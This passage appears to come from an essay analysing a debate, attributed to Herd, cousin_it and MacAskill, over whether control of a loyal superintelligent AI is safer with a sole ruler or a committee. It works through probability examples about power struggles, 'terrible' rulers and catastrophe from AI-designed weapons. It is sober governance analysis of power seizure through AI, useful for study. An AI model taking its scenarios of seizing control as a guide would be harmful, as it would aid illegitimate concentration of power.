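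Terrible members may also start more struggles. Suppose that committees with such a member have an 80 per cent chance of a struggle and other committees have a 20 per cent chance. The chance across all committees is 34 per cent, below the 44 per cent threshold, but a terrible member would still take over more than 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice the risk from a sole ruler. The threshold therefore applies to the chance of a struggle in committees that have a terrible member, and people may not know which committees those are.

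The 5 per cent figure for a sole ruler applies if someone can choose the ruler without a fight. If the same five people instead fight to become sole ruler, and terrible people win half the struggles they enter, the risk is about 11 per cent. Sharing power could then never be riskier than sole rule, because at worst it would lead to the same struggle later.

Herd could reasonably object that a sole ruler would be less likely to be terrible than a committee member, since he thinks security improves people and competition makes them worse. Suppose the chance of being terrible falls to 2.5 per cent for a secure sole ruler and rises to 10 per cent for each committee member. Sharing is then riskier if the chance of a struggle exceeds 25 per cent, even if the winner is random.

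The calculation also ignores damage from the struggle itself. Suppose that one struggle in ten ends in catastrophe whoever wins, perhaps because the losing side uses weapons that the AI designed. With a random winner, a struggle then carries a risk of 10 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 90, or 14.5 per cent. Sharing is now riskier than sole rule if the chance of a struggle is above about 34 per cent, whereas without this damage it was never riskier.

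Other omissions could favour either side. A terrible member who never wins a struggle can still block decisions or make threats. Decent colleagues might restrain a member who would have behaved badly alone. If the five members are so alike that either all or none of them are terrible, sharing control leaves the risk at 5 per cent. The calculation also treats every ruler who isn't terrible as equally good, which contradicts the argument about moral diversity.

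### How long an arrangement lasts and how good it is

Herd argues that widely distributed power is unlikely to remain stable and that secure power improves rulers. The first claim is about how long an arrangement would last, and the second is about how good its rule would be. These can differ, since a terrible person with a loyal superintelligence might have the most durable government in history. A committee that handed its AI to an elected body after five years might have done exactly what its members hoped, even though it did not last.

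Shared rule can be the better choice even if it often breaks down. Suppose that permanent sole rule is worth 60, shared rule is worth 90 if it lasts, and shared rule that breaks down is worth 40, counting the damage from the struggle and the rule of whoever wins. If shared rule breaks down 40 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 on average. It is worse than sole rule only if it breaks down more than 60 per cent of the time.

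Herd and cousin_it also have different periods in mind. Herd mainly asks where the world would end up after a very long time, and accepts that the early years could be rough. cousin_it expects competition among the powerful to continue and to leave everyone else poor. Someone could agree with Herd that most rulers would improve over several centuries and still not want to live under one in the meantime.

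The treaty in MacAskill's plan is deliberately temporary. *AGI and World Government* defends this choice by arguing that people should be able to design a better permanent government with more time and the help of advanced AI. But a partner who expects to do badly in the renegotiation has a reason to seize control first.
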